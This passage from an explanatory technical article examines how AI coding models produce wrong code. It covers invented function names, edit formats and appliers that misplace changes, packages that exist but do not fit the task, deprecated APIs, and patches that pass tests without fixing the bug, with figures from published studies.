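If the three tokens of a name had probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, then $c = 0.60$, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the system would search. GPT-4o triggered a search for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. In this test, token probabilities tracked correctness well. The selective method also did better than searching every time on rare functions, probably because GPT-4o could already use some of them correctly and a wrong entry could cause errors there too.

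A model can invent function names even when it has a full list of the correct ones. In *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) asked three models to recommend up to five functions from each of 2,397 classes (groups of related functions) in Java's standard library. Between 58% and 84% of the recommendations were wrong. When the researchers supplied a list of correct functions, at least 27.9% were still wrong. The grading was strict, since a real function with the wrong return type counted as an error, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

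### Using the invented name as a search query

Public documentation does not cover the functions in a company's own code, which the model may never have seen. *De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024) describes a way to find them by using the name the model invented as a search query, since it often resembles the real one.

In the paper's example, a programmer wants a function that returns the documents most relevant to a keyword. The method works as follows:

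1. Software indexes the project in advance, recording the name, parameters and any description of each function.
2. The model writes a first attempt. It sorts the documents by `x.score`, but the documents have no `score`.
3. The software compares that line with the index and finds `relevance(document, keyword)`, a real function in another file.
4. It adds this signature to the top of the prompt as a comment.
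5. The model tries again, and this time it calls `relevance`. The software can repeat the search with the new attempt.

Searching with the programmer's unfinished code would not have worked here, because it led back to a function that the code already used.

To compare two pieces of code, the software converts each into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, which a separate model has learned to make similar for code with similar meaning. The similarity of two embeddings $v_1$ and $v_2$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

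$$\text{similarity} = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{|v_1|\,|v_2|}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0.

Eghbali and Pradel tested the method on 440 gaps in Python projects with four models that are now very old: UniXcoder, two versions of CodeGen, and StarCoder+. Depending on the model, the share of function calls that exactly matched the original code rose from 4.8–8.3% to 5.9–13.4%. This was a relative gain of 24% to 61%, but most calls were still wrong. The starting rates were low partly because the researchers removed the gaps that a model could already fill exactly. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, since the method was scored on the best of several attempts.

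The search was the main weakness. In a sample of 20 gaps for each model, the original code made 22 to 25 calls, but the prompt included the right function for only two to six of them. The search usually failed because the first attempt was too different from the right code to be a useful query.

### When the nearest real name is the wrong one

A search for the nearest name nearly always returns something, even when the project has no suitable function. Suppose the model writes `retry_download(url)`, which does not exist. Python would raise an error as soon as it ran the call. But the closest function in the project may be `retry_later(url)`, which only queues the address. If the model uses that function on its second attempt, the code will do the wrong thing without raising an error.

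The same thing could happen with `retries` and the Requests documentation. One similar name, `max_retries`, is relevant but belongs to the adapter, so `get` rejects it too. Another, `max_redirects`, limits how many times a website can forward a request to another address. Setting it to 3 on a session raises no error and adds no retries, but makes some downloads fail that would otherwise have worked.

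Eghbali and Pradel suggest that the software could stop searching when even the best match has low similarity. This would help when the right function does not exist yet, but it would not exclude `retry_later`, whose name is very similar to the invented one. The function's description is more useful here. If the index states that `retry_later` waits until the next night, the model could detect the conflict, which the name and parameter list alone would not show. Offering several candidates may also help. In Jain and colleagues' test, a single search result harmed StarCoder2 3B's performance on common functions the most, and two or more results recovered part of the loss.

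A model can also call the right function with the wrong arguments. In one of Eghbali and Pradel's tests, a model reversed a function's two arguments, and adding the signature to the prompt corrected the order. They label the final code in their `relevance` example correct, but it calls `relevance(keyword, doc)`, although the signature puts the document first. This may be only a slip in the illustration. In a real project, though, both arguments would be text, so a type checker would accept the call, and the program would rank the documents by the wrong comparison without raising an error.

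## Edits aimed at text that is not in the file

An edit to an existing file needs a location as well as new code, and a model can get the location wrong even when every function the code calls is real. The program that applies the edit has only the edit and the file, so whether it can detect a wrong location depends mostly on the edit format, the form in which the model writes the change.

### One change in four formats

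Suppose the file with the download function reads as follows, and the programmer wants to raise the timeout from 10 seconds to 30. The line numbers are not part of the file.

```
1  import requests
2
3  def download(url, path):
4      r = requests.get(url, timeout=10)
5      with open(path, "wb") as f:
6          f.write(r.content)
```

In a full rewrite, the model outputs the whole file again with `timeout=30` in line 4. It doesn't have to specify where the edit goes, but it has to reproduce every other line exactly. If it writes `"ab"` instead of `"wb"` in line 5, the applier saves that too, and the program will add each new download to the end of the old file instead of replacing it, with no error message. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real sessions with the assistant OpenClaw, describes a worse loss, in which some agents tried to repair a file they had read only in part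 and core functions disappeared from it.

A line-number edit is much shorter:

```
Replace line 4 with:
    r = requests.get(url, timeout=30)
```

Here the line number is the only thing the model has to get right about the existing file. If somebody has added a line at the top since the model read the file, line 4 is now `def download(url, path):`, and the edit overwrites it. The applier still reports success. Python can't parse the resulting file, but the error appears only when something tries to run it. In a longer function, the edit might overwrite a line, such as a check that the address is valid, and nobody might notice for weeks that it is gone.

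A unified diff is the format that version control tools such as Git use to display changes:

```
@@ -3,3 +3,3 @@
 def download(url, path):
-    r = requests.get(url, timeout=10)
+    r = requests.get(url, timeout=30)
     with open(path, "wb") as f:
```

The header gives the position as three lines starting at line 3, both before and after the change. A minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add. The unmarked lines are context, and standard diffs include three of them on each side of the change. The model has to reproduce the numbers, the context and the removed line. A program such as GNU `patch` then compares the context and the removed line with the file. If they match a little further up or down, it makes the change there, so a wrong line number alone usually does no harm. If they don't match anywhere, it rejects the change.

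The last format is a search-and-replace block:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    r = requests.get(url, timeout=10)
=======
    r = requests.get(url, timeout=30)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The quoted old text is the anchor, and the model has to copy it character for character, including leading spaces. A strict applier rejects an anchor that is not in the file, such as the misquoted `response = requests.get(url)` from the earlier example.

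Many current agents work this way. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reprints the description of one agent's edit tool. An edit fails unless the old text matches exactly and occurs only once, and the agent has read the file earlier in the conversation. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs, gives its editing model similar rules but adds a risky one, that an empty search part means "rewrite the entire file". A model that left the search part blank by mistake would replace all six lines above with one.

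### Pass rates by format

*To Diff or Not to Diff* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the edit format matters. (This is a different team from the one behind the Honda Civic experiment.) The team fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, to write edits in different formats, then tested each copy on Python editing and bug-fixing tasks. The table shows how often a single attempt passed the tests, averaged over five sets of results.

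| Format | What locates the change | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | Nothing needed | 57.1% |
| Minimal diff, no context lines | Line numbers | 14.1% |
| Minimal diff, with numbered lines in the prompt | Line numbers | 31.1% |
| Unified diff | Line numbers | 33.2% |
| Unified diff, with numbered lines in the prompt | Line numbers | 37.7% |
| Diff with the shortest unique quotation | Quoted text | 45.7% |
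| Diff with at least three lines of context | Quoted text | 54.4% |
| Function-level diff | Quoted text of the whole function | 57.3% |

Before any fine-tuning, the same model passed 48.7% of the tasks with full rewrites. It therefore passed fewer tasks after being trained to use line numbers than it had with no training, even when the prompt showed the number of every line.

The poor result for unified diffs is little evidence of how the format would perform with `patch`, because Cheng and colleagues wrote their own applier, which ignored the context lines and used only the line numbers. They did this so that slightly malformed diffs would still apply, and nearly all of them did. A linter, a program that checks code for obvious faults, then found extensive damage in the results. Without the context check, the applier would rarely reject a diff because of a wrong line number.

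Edits located by quoted context often failed to apply because the model quoted too little text to identify a single place. A function-level diff avoids this by quoting the whole old function before giving the new one. Cheng and colleagues attribute its success to the fact that models learn from complete, well-formed code, so they can write a whole function more easily than a few loose lines. The longer quotation probably also helps, since two functions are rarely identical.

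The difference between 57.3% and 57.1% is too small to matter. Function-level diffs scored 1.4 points below full rewrites on a second model and 1.0 point above them on a third. Model size made a larger difference for the minimal diff, which uses line numbers. It passed 23.1% of the tasks with the 14-billion-parameter version of the model, up from 14.1%. Today's leading models are far larger and would presumably do better, so the ranking of the formats is more reliable than the percentages.

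Full rewrites are accurate, but their length makes it hard to use them for every edit. On 80 tasks with longer code, they averaged 648 tokens, compared with 547 for function-level diffs. Those files were still short. In a file of 2,000 lines, a full rewrite would reproduce 1,999 unchanged lines to change one number, and each reproduced line is another chance for an unintended change.

### Correct quotations that match twice

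A model can copy the old text exactly and still change the wrong place. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) tested this with search-and-replace blocks that a program derived from the correct answers, which ruled out model error. Of 97 edits, 11 still produced the wrong file: 6 of 31 in prose documents, 2 of 33 in Python and 3 of 33 in JavaScript. In all 11, the search text occurred more than once and the tool applying the edit changed the first occurrence.

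Suppose the file above also had a `check_link` function before `download`, with the same request line. The one-line block would then raise the timeout in `check_link` and leave `download` unchanged. The file would still parse and run, and the applier would report success.

These failures come from the applier's rule more than from the format. An applier that requires a unique match would have refused all 11 edits. The model could then retry with a longer quotation, and here it would be enough to add the line `def download(url, path):`. All 97 edits were correct with unified diffs, but that format used 43% more tokens in total.

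Even a unique match can be in the wrong place. If the programmer changes the timeout in `download` to 15 by hand after the model has read the file, the old text, with `timeout=10`, occurs only once, in `check_link`. A strict applier would accept the edit and change the wrong function. To prevent this, the system has to check whether the file has changed since the model last read it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that records when it reads each file and rejects an edit if the file's modification time is later.

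### When the file has shifted

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), which also covers shell commands, provides the most direct measurement of silent failures in this step. It uses 640 edits to 224 real Python files. For each edit, Althoubi specified the correct finished file, expressed the change in several formats, and then inserted or deleted lines above the target or changed the indentation. Because the correct result was known in advance, Althoubi could classify every trial as a success, a clean failure or a silent failure.

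| Format | Applied correctly | Refused | Silently misapplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search block, exact match | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Search block, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Search block, fuzzy match | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff with GNU `patch` | 37.5–53.6% | 46.4–62.5% | 0% |
| Line numbers, after a one-line shift | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

On undisturbed files, all of these formats worked every time, but edits that replaced a whole function by name hit the wrong function 12.7% of the time. This happened because a Python file can contain several functions with the same name, such as the `__init__` methods of different classes. Cheng and colleagues' function-level diffs avoid this problem by quoting the function's text instead of giving its name.

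The 99.1% figure is true almost by definition. If everything in a file moves down by one line, an edit that uses the old line number must land one line too high. The figure shows that nothing in the format can stop such an edit, but it does not measure how often files shift. An agent can easily cause a shift itself by adding an import at the top of a file, and then use the old line numbers further down.

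Liu found the same fragility in a format that copies ranges of lines from the old file. Randomly moving each end of a range by at most one line cut the share of correct results from 100% to 15%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu trained on this format got the ends of its ranges wrong in most attempts, though the model was small and had at most 385 training examples.

Althoubi's "silent" also means only that the applier reports no error. Some of the corrupted files would no longer parse, and a syntax check right after the edit would catch them, much as the linter did in Cheng and colleagues' test. The check would miss a misplaced edit that leaves the code valid.

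The zero rates of misplaced edits for search blocks depend on the applier refusing any block that has more than one match. When Althoubi let it take the first match, exact blocks went to the wrong place 2.0% of the time and blocks that ignored spacing did so 2.3% of the time. Liu found a higher rate of 11% under the same rule, possibly because the derived search texts were short.

Line numbers can also be paired with a check on the line's content. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) describes an edit tool that shows the model each line with its number and a short code computed from its content, such as `4:a3`. The model refers to `4:a3` instead of quoting the line. If line 4 has changed, its code will normally be different, and the applier rejects the edit. With two hexadecimal digits, as here, a changed line has about a 1 in 256 chance of keeping the same code.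 Identical lines, such as two closing braces in a row, always share a code, so a shift from one to the other would go unnoticed.

### How close a match has to be

Exact matching refused more than four-fifths of the disturbed edits, which is why many appliers accept near matches. This is fuzzy matching. A common measure of similarity, available in Python's standard library, is

$$s = \frac{2M}{T}$$

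where $M$ is the number of characters in the stretches that both texts share and $T$ is the total number of characters in the two texts. The misquoted line `response = requests.get(url)` has 28 characters, and the real one, `r = requests.get(url, timeout=10)`, has 33 without its indentation. They share 21, so $s = 42/61$, or about 0.69.

An applier that accepted this match would find the line the model meant but still break the program, because the replacement stores the result in `response` and line 6 of the file uses `r`. A misquoted anchor suggests that the model also has the surrounding code wrong. Refusing the edit so that the model rereads the file can fix both errors.

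Similarity is also a poor way to choose between two similar lines. Suppose the file makes one request with `timeout=10` and another with `timeout=60`, and the model quotes the line with `timeout=20`. The quotation differs from each real line by one character, so both score 0.97. An applier that picks the best match can then choose between them only by their order in the file.

Althoubi's remedy, called Robust-Apply, handles both problems. It takes these steps:

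1. If the anchor is smaller than a minimum size of 2, refuse.
2. Look for an exact match, then for a match that ignores differences in spacing. If there is exactly one, apply the edit there.
3. Otherwise, find the two most similar passages in the file, with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$.
4. Apply the edit at the best match only if it is similar enough and clearly ahead of the runner-up:

$$s_1 \ge 0.90 \quad\text{and}\quad s_1 - s_2 \ge 0.20$$

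5. In all other cases, refuse.

If the two best matches scored 0.93 and 0.88, Robust-Apply would reject the edit because the lead is only 0.05, even though the best match is above the minimum of 0.90. If they scored 0.94 and 0.60, it would apply the edit because the lead is 0.34. No score can exceed 1, so a near match is never applied if the runner-up scores above 0.80. Robust-Apply therefore works almost like a strict applier in files full of repeated code. It also correctly rejects the edit in the case of Liu's duplicates, where two exact matches both score 1 and the lead is zero.

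The paper does not give a unit for the minimum size. If the unit is lines, Robust-Apply would reject the one-line search block for the timeout until the model also quoted a neighboring line.

Robust-Apply silently misapplied one edit in 8,320 trials (0.01%). In that case, `patch` had ignored part of the context and accepted the change at a shifted position, which a stricter setting would prevent. The rate of silent errors stayed at or below 0.05% with floors from 0.85 to 0.95 and margins from 0.10 to 0.30, so the exact thresholds were not critical.

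The danger of fuzzy matching without such limits is clearest in edits with several parts, where plain fuzzy matching silently misapplied 39% of edits and never refused one. Althoubi attributes this to each part having a shorter anchor, which resembles more places in the file. The number of parts alone cannot explain the rate, because if each part of a two-part edit failed independently 2.3% of the time, only about 4.5% of edits would contain an error. Exact search blocks and unified diffs still had no silent failures.

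### A more permissive design

Bui's agent, OpenDev, accepts much looser matches. Its edit tool tries nine methods in order and stops at the first that succeeds:

1. Match the text exactly.
2. Ignore spaces at the ends of lines.
3. Match the first and last lines and score the text between them, with a floor of 0.3 when several passages qualify.
4. Treat any run of spaces as one space.
5. Ignore indentation and blank lines.
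6. Convert written-out codes such as `\n` into the characters they represent.
7. Trim the quotation and extend a partial match to whole lines.
8. Match the first and last lines that are not empty and score every candidate passage, with a floor of 0.5.
9. Compare trimmed lines one by one across the whole file.

The floors of 0.3 and 0.5 apply only to passages whose first and last lines already match, so they are not directly comparable with Robust-Apply's 0.90, but they are still low. Many blocks of Python begin with `try:` and end with `return None`, and two such blocks can do entirely different things in between. The order of the methods adds a risk, because the third can accept a loose match before the fourth looks for a passage that differs only in spacing.

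Besides checking for stale files, OpenDev reports an error if a match is ambiguous. After each edit, it uses a language server, a program that analyzes code for editors, to find new errors and passes up to 20 of them to the model. Bui does not mention requiring the best match to beat the second-best by some margin. None of these checks would catch a misplaced edit that leaves valid code in a freshly read file.

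The applier uses nine methods because an earlier version with only two, an exact match and one that ignored surrounding spaces, caused more "content not found" errors than anything else. Bui reports that the longer chain resolved the vast majority of failed edits, but gives no figures for this or for how often the looser methods changed the wrong place. An applier that never rejected an edit would also report no failures, so a fall in error messages is not evidence that the edits were applied correctly.

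### What refusing costs

Robust-Apply correctly applied 51% of the disturbed single edits, compared with 98% for plain fuzzy matching. On undisturbed files it lost nothing, as long as the edit quoted existing text.

Out of 1,000 disturbed edits, fuzzy matching applies about 977 correctly and silently misapplies 23. Robust-Apply applies about 510 correctly and rejects nearly all the rest. It avoids the 23 silent errors but loses 467 good edits, about 20 for each error avoided. If an agent needs one extra round to reread the file and retry after each rejection, Robust-Apply is the better choice when a silent error would add more than about 20 rounds of work. An agent whose tests cover the changed code may find the error sooner than that, but 20 rounds is a low estimate for an agent working unsupervised on untested code. Althoubi similarly recommends loose matching only where tests or a review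 will catch a wrong edit.

These numbers depend on the mix of disturbances, which Althoubi generated with a program. The study included only nine edits by a real model, all of them valid, so it cannot show how often models misquote a file or how often files change while models are editing them. None of these appliers can check whether the change itself is right.

Both kinds of clean failure occur in the logs of real agents. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) examined agents fixing bugs in Python projects and found that replacements typically failed either because the text to be replaced occurred several times or because formatting or spacing kept the applier from finding it. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that weaker models had more failed edits than stronger ones, and that "string not found" errors were more common in runs that did not solve the task. Hard tasks could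 cause both the errors and the unsolved runs, so this does not show that failed edits caused the runs to fail.

An agent can recover from these errors quickly. In one *RealClawBench* run, GPT-5.5 got an error saying that the text it was trying to replace was not in the file, so it reread the file and made the change.

The applier has to enforce the rule that a model must read a file before editing it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that in OpenCode the model is told an edit will fail unless it has read the file first, but the code contains no such check. A model that ignores the instruction gets no error for doing so, and the only remaining safeguard is that the old text in its edit must match the file.

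### Formats the model has not learned

Models can also get the edit format wrong, and they do so more often when the format is unfamiliar, much as they do with facts. Cheng and colleagues gave three larger models a description and one example of a new format, similar to function-level diffs but with smaller blocks. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced no valid edit in 58% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 40%, compared with 7% for GPT-5. The first two models often wrote ordinary unified diffs instead, which the applier could not use.

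Bölük saw something similar with the patch format that OpenAI designed for its Codex agent. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%, presumably because neither model had trained on the format. Bölük then tested 16 models with three edit tools on 180 small bugs planted in files from React. Grok Code Fast 1 fixed 6.7% of the bugs with the patch format and 68.3% with the coded line numbers. Bölük built the winning tool and designed the test, but a favorable choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference for the same model.

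Newer models can make errors in edit requests that older ones do not. Ronacher (2026) reports in *Better Models* that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique` and `matchCase`, to requests for the edit tool of Pi, an open-source agent. Older Claude models did not. In every faulty request that Ronacher inspected, the text to be replaced and its replacement were correct, but Pi rejected the request because of the extra fields. Opus 4.8 made this error about 20% of the time when Ronacher continued one user's long session, but never in response to a short, fresh request.

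Ronacher suspects that the newer models were trained with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, whose edit tool has a different layout and silently discards unknown fields. Training with that tool would not penalize an invented field. Anthropic has not published enough about its training for others to test this. Turning on a strict mode, which appears to prevent the model from writing field names the tool does not define, eliminated the problem in Ronacher's runs.

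Discarding the extra fields would also have let these edits through, but it can hide a conflict. If a model writes `requireUnique: true` and the target text appears twice, an applier that ignores the field may change the first match without reporting an error, even though the edit required a unique match.

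## Suggestions that exist but do not fit

Suppose a programmer wants to extract tables from PDF files and a model suggests `pip install tabula`. The command works because PyPI has a package with that name, but the package formats tables as plain text and does not read PDFs. PyPI's *tabula* page describes it only as "Ascii table", and Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, dates its last release to November 2012. The programmer needs `tabula-py`. PyPI's *tabula-py* page describes a tool that reads tables in a PDF and lists a release from November 2026.

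Both names pass a registry lookup, which establishes only that somebody has published a package under each one. PyPI warns that it cannot guarantee the suitability of any package. Checking for the module does not distinguish the packages either, since both use the module name `tabula`. According to tabula-py's *FAQ*, the two conflict, and `from tabula import read_pdf` can fail for users who have installed the wrong one. The error is misleading because it points to `read_pdf`, so an agent might conclude that the function does not exist rather than that the wrong package is installed.

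### Correct imports that look like wrong packages

Schipper took this example and three others from *Names Can Hurt*, whose detector classified 823 package names in code from two Llama models. The detector flagged 179 as hallucinated, but about half of those (90) were on PyPI. The paper concludes that an existence check would have caught only the other half.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because the detector also reads import statements and may have counted correct ones as errors, as Churilov's first count did. Of the 90 flags, 54 are for the import names of six well-known packages: `pil` (36 flags), which is the import name of the image library Pillow, and `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. The detector translates an import name into a package name only when PyPI has no package under the import name, and all six of these are registered there.

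The detector judges registered packages mostly by whether they list maintainers and link to GitHub. Those signs can reveal neglect, but they are little help in judging whether a package fits the task. The `haystack` package on PyPI searches a running program's memory for data structures, while most people who ask a model about Haystack want `haystack-ai`, a framework for building applications on language models. Weekly updates would make `haystack` look better maintained, but it would still be the wrong package. A check for fit has to compare the package's description with the task, and for `tabula` the two-word description on its PyPI page would be enough.

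Registries also contain so many names that a match is weak evidence that a suggestion is correct. Schipper wrote a script to collect package names from a month of agent logs, and its first version accidentally picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries", all of which were registered as packages.

### Renaming the wrong variable

A next-edit system can make a similar error inside a single file. In this made-up example, the line numbers are not part of the file:

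```
1   def count_archives(paths):
2       count = 0
3       for path in paths:
4           if path.endswith(".zip"):
5               count += 1
6       return count
7
8   def failure_message(log):
9       count = len(log.failures)
10      return f"{count} downloads failed"
```

The programmer changes `count` to `zip_count` in line 2. The system should propose the same change in lines 5 and 6, but it might also propose it in lines 9 and 10, where `count` is a different variable.

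A plain text search for `count` matches all of these lines, and also the function name in line 1. Searching for whole words excludes line 1 but not lines 9 and 10. To tell the two variables apart, software has to resolve each name, which means finding the definition it refers to:

1. It starts from the file as it was before the edit, when line 2 still defined `count`.
2. In Python, a variable assigned inside a function normally belongs to that function alone. The uses in lines 5 and 6 therefore refer to line 2.
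3. Line 9 creates a separate variable in `failure_message`, and line 10 refers to that one.
4. The rename applies to lines 2, 5 and 6 only.

If the system wrongly changes line 10 alone, Python raises an error when something calls `failure_message`, unless the file defines another `zip_count` outside the function. If it changes both line 9 and line 10, the program behaves exactly as before, so no test of its behavior can catch the mistake. But a variable called `zip_count` now holds the number of failed downloads, which will mislead the next person or model to read the code.

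*Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) shows how such matches can spread errors outside programming. In the paper, a system used text matching to apply expert corrections across a collection of drug descriptions. Six of the 159 corrections caused all 139 false matches, because one drug's name occurred inside another's, as "tretinoin" does in "isotretinoin". A model then rewrote 115 descriptions that had been correct. Whole-word matching would probably have prevented these errors, but it cannot distinguish two variables that are both called `count`.

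Resolving names, by contrast, can find too little. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that during a rename, a language server missed one mention of a function because it was in a comment, but text search found it. A server can also return an incomplete list while it is still indexing a project. For a function used in 108 TypeScript files, it first returned one reference and took about ten seconds to find the rest. A reasonable compromise is to rename the resolved references automatically and show the remaining text matches to the programmer.

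Some renames also go beyond a single variable. The programmer in the example might want to call the function `count_zips` as well, but the code does not show whether they do. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) found that 57% of code changes containing a rename were part of such a coordinated set. Agents often find many plausible places to rename but lose track of the scope the developer intended, so the paper's tool records that scope and adjusts it as the developer accepts or rejects suggestions. Mistakes can do more damage when a tool applies renames automatically. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) trains a system to call an editor's own rename command, and warns that using the command in the wrong situation can spread incorrect changes across many files.

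### How often next-edit systems make unwanted suggestions

Even a correct edit can be unwanted when it appears. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes MustAvoid, a set of recorded editing sessions that tests whether a model avoids undesirable suggestions. To teach the model when not to suggest an edit, the Microsoft teams included examples where no edit was the right response. These made up 45% of the examples in the first round of fine-tuning.

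*Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for making a needed edit and for leaving code alone. The researchers work at ByteDance, which runs its own coding assistant, and compared a new model with the company's previous one and with a competitor's, Mercury-Coder.

| Model | Correct edit when one was needed | No edit when none was needed | Undid the user's latest change |
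|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's previous model | 45.9% | 91.7% | 9.0% |
| Mercury-Coder | 32.0% | 54.3% | 52.5% |
| Diff Diffusion, best version | 50.0% | 96.4% | 10.0% |

The middle column matters a lot if most pauses in typing need no suggestion. If 20 of every 100 pauses need an edit, ByteDance's previous model would make about 9 correct edits and interrupt about 7 times when no edit was needed. Diff Diffusion would make 10 correct edits and interrupt 3 times, while Mercury-Coder would make 6 and interrupt 37 times. The comparison with Mercury-Coder may be unfair, because ByteDance designed the test and trained its own models for this kind of task.

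In live use, programmers accepted 23.8% of the previous model's suggestions and 24.0% of Diff Diffusion's, even after Xu and colleagues excluded suggestions that users rejected almost immediately. Some of the other three-quarters may have been correct, since a programmer may ignore a good suggestion and type the change by hand. Presentation also affects the numbers. With the same model, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions after the Copilot editor stopped repeating suggestions they had ignored.

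These measurements can also miss a consistent fault. An earlier version of the Copilot model sometimes wrote the right new lines but put them one or more lines away from where they belonged. For example, if the programmer was adding a `password` field after each `email` field, the model might put it before `email`. The Microsoft teams discovered this by using the system themselves, after their offline tests and live experiments had missed it. They then added such cases to a set of 19 that they use to screen new versions.

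Filtering suggestions by what the programmer is currently doing can help, but it can also remove good ones. *EditFlow* (2026) tests whether a proposed edit follows naturally from the most recent one. In one failure, the correct suggestion followed from the second most recent edit, so the filter held it back for later and eventually discarded it.

### Outdated and misused functions

A function can also stop fitting over time. In 2019 the developers of PyTorch, a machine learning library, deprecated `torch.gels`, a function for solving least-squares problems. This means they told programmers to stop using it, and they recommended `torch.lstsq` instead. In 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A model trained on code from 2020 would have learned `torch.lstsq` as the current name. A deprecated function still passes an existence check until the developers remove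 it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, tested whether models suggest deprecated functions, using 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They collected 9,022 pieces of public code that used a deprecated function and 19,103 that used a replacement, cut each off just before the call, and asked seven models to continue. All seven models, now long out of date, suggested deprecated functions, and how often they did so depended significantly on the surrounding code. The researchers blame old code in the training data and say the models have no information about deprecation when they write the call.

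Their more successful remedy replaces the old name with the new one and has the model write the arguments again. It fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls made by each open model. Rewriting the arguments matters because `torch.linalg.lstsq` takes its two main arguments in the opposite order from `torch.lstsq`. If both are square matrices of the same size, changing only the name makes the program solve a different problem without raising an error.

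Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, offer a broader classification based on thousands of wrong calls by StarCoder-7B and the 2024 version of Copilot. It has four types, illustrated here with the download task:

| Type of misuse | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent: a real function that does the wrong job | `retry_later(url)` |
| Hallucination: a function or parameter that does not exist | `requests.get(url, retries=3)` |
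| Missing item: a necessary parameter or call left out | Creating a session but never attaching the adapter that retries |
| Redundancy: an unnecessary call | Downloading the file a second time before saving it |

Only hallucination misuse involves something that does not exist. A signature check can also catch a missing parameter if the function always requires it, but it cannot catch a missing call. The other examples in the table use real functions with valid arguments.

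### Patches that pass every test

If a suggestion uses real functions, the obvious next step is to run the project's tests. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a passing result proves. The study used 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects that includes the developers' fixes and tests. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the faulty functions and had to write patches without tools or any way to run the code.

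In the simplest setting, 21.0% to 26.3% of the patches passed every developer-written test, depending on the model. In three other settings, the models also saw some of the tests and had to identify the ones that exposed the bug, predict which lines would run, or write additional tests. In these settings, 26.7% to 55.9% of the patches passed, though the extra information in the prompt may explain much of the improvement.

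The researchers examined 812 patches from those three settings by hand and classed 590 of them (72.7%) as hallucinated. Their definition is broad. It covers every patch that did not compile or failed a test, as well as patches that passed but did not do what the developers' fix does. Many of the 590 are therefore ordinary wrong fixes. Adding up the counts for the three models gives these totals:

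| Fault | Patches | Share of the 590 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code that did not cause the bug | 271 | 45.9% |
| Changed the right code but used the wrong strategy | 109 | 18.5% |
| Referred to a name that does not exist | 65 | 11.0% |
| Fixed only part of the problem | 52 | 8.8% |
| Other faults | 93 | 15.8% |

Only about one in nine hallucinated patches referred to something that did not exist, and compiling the code exposed those. Most of the others used real names but did not fix the bug.

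The paper states that 16.38% of the hallucinated patches passed every developer-written test. No whole number out of the 590 hallucinated patches gives that percentage, but 133 out of all 812 patches does. If 133 is the correct count, 22.5% of the hallucinated patches passed.

The share of passing patches that were wrong is more useful for deciding whether to trust a passing patch. The 222 patches without a hallucination all passed, by definition. Adding the 133 hallucinated patches that also passed gives 355, of which 37% were wrong. Using the paper's percentage as printed gives about 97 out of 319, or 30%. By either count, roughly a third of the patches that passed every test did not do what the developers intended. The researchers compared each patch with the developers' fix, so they may have marked some valid alternatives as wrong. Their two annotators mostly agreed, with an initial score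 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### A comparison made the wrong way round

Claude's patch for a bug in Closure, a JavaScript compiler, shows how small such an error can be. When a JavaScript program tests whether a value is a function, the compiler works out which types the value could still have if the test passes and if it fails.

The code does this with the `isSubtype` method. `A.isSubtype(B)` is true if every value of type A is also a value of type B. If the value is not a function, the compiler should rule out a type only when all its values are functions. The developers' fix therefore checks `type.isSubtype(ctorType)`, where `ctorType` represents functions in general. Cai and colleagues report that Claude's patch, like the faulty code, used `ctorType.isSubtype(type)` in both branches. That checks instead whether all functions belong to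 the type.

In simplified form, these are the results when the value is not a function:

| Possible type | Correct result | Result with Claude's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in general | Rule out | Rule out |
| Any object | Keep | Rule out |
| One particular kind of function | Rule out | Keep |

A test that covers only the first row would pass. The second row is a serious error because the compiler would rule out a type the value could easily have. Although JavaScript functions are objects, most objects are not functions. The yes branch needs a different method, so the developers' fix uses `getGreatestSubtype` there to find the part of the type that consists of functions.

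The Java compiler cannot detect the mistake, because `isSubtype` accepts any type and returns true or false in either direction. The paper does not report whether this patch passed the project's tests, but it lists incorrect use of a real function among the faults that such tests can miss.

### What types, tests and requirements can establish

Type checks establish that the parts of a program can be connected, and programmers can make these checks more informative by using more specific types. If `download` has to return a `SavedFile` and `retry_later` returns a `QueuedJob`, a type checker will reject code that returns one in place of the other. If neither function returns anything, the checker has no difference in return type to detect.

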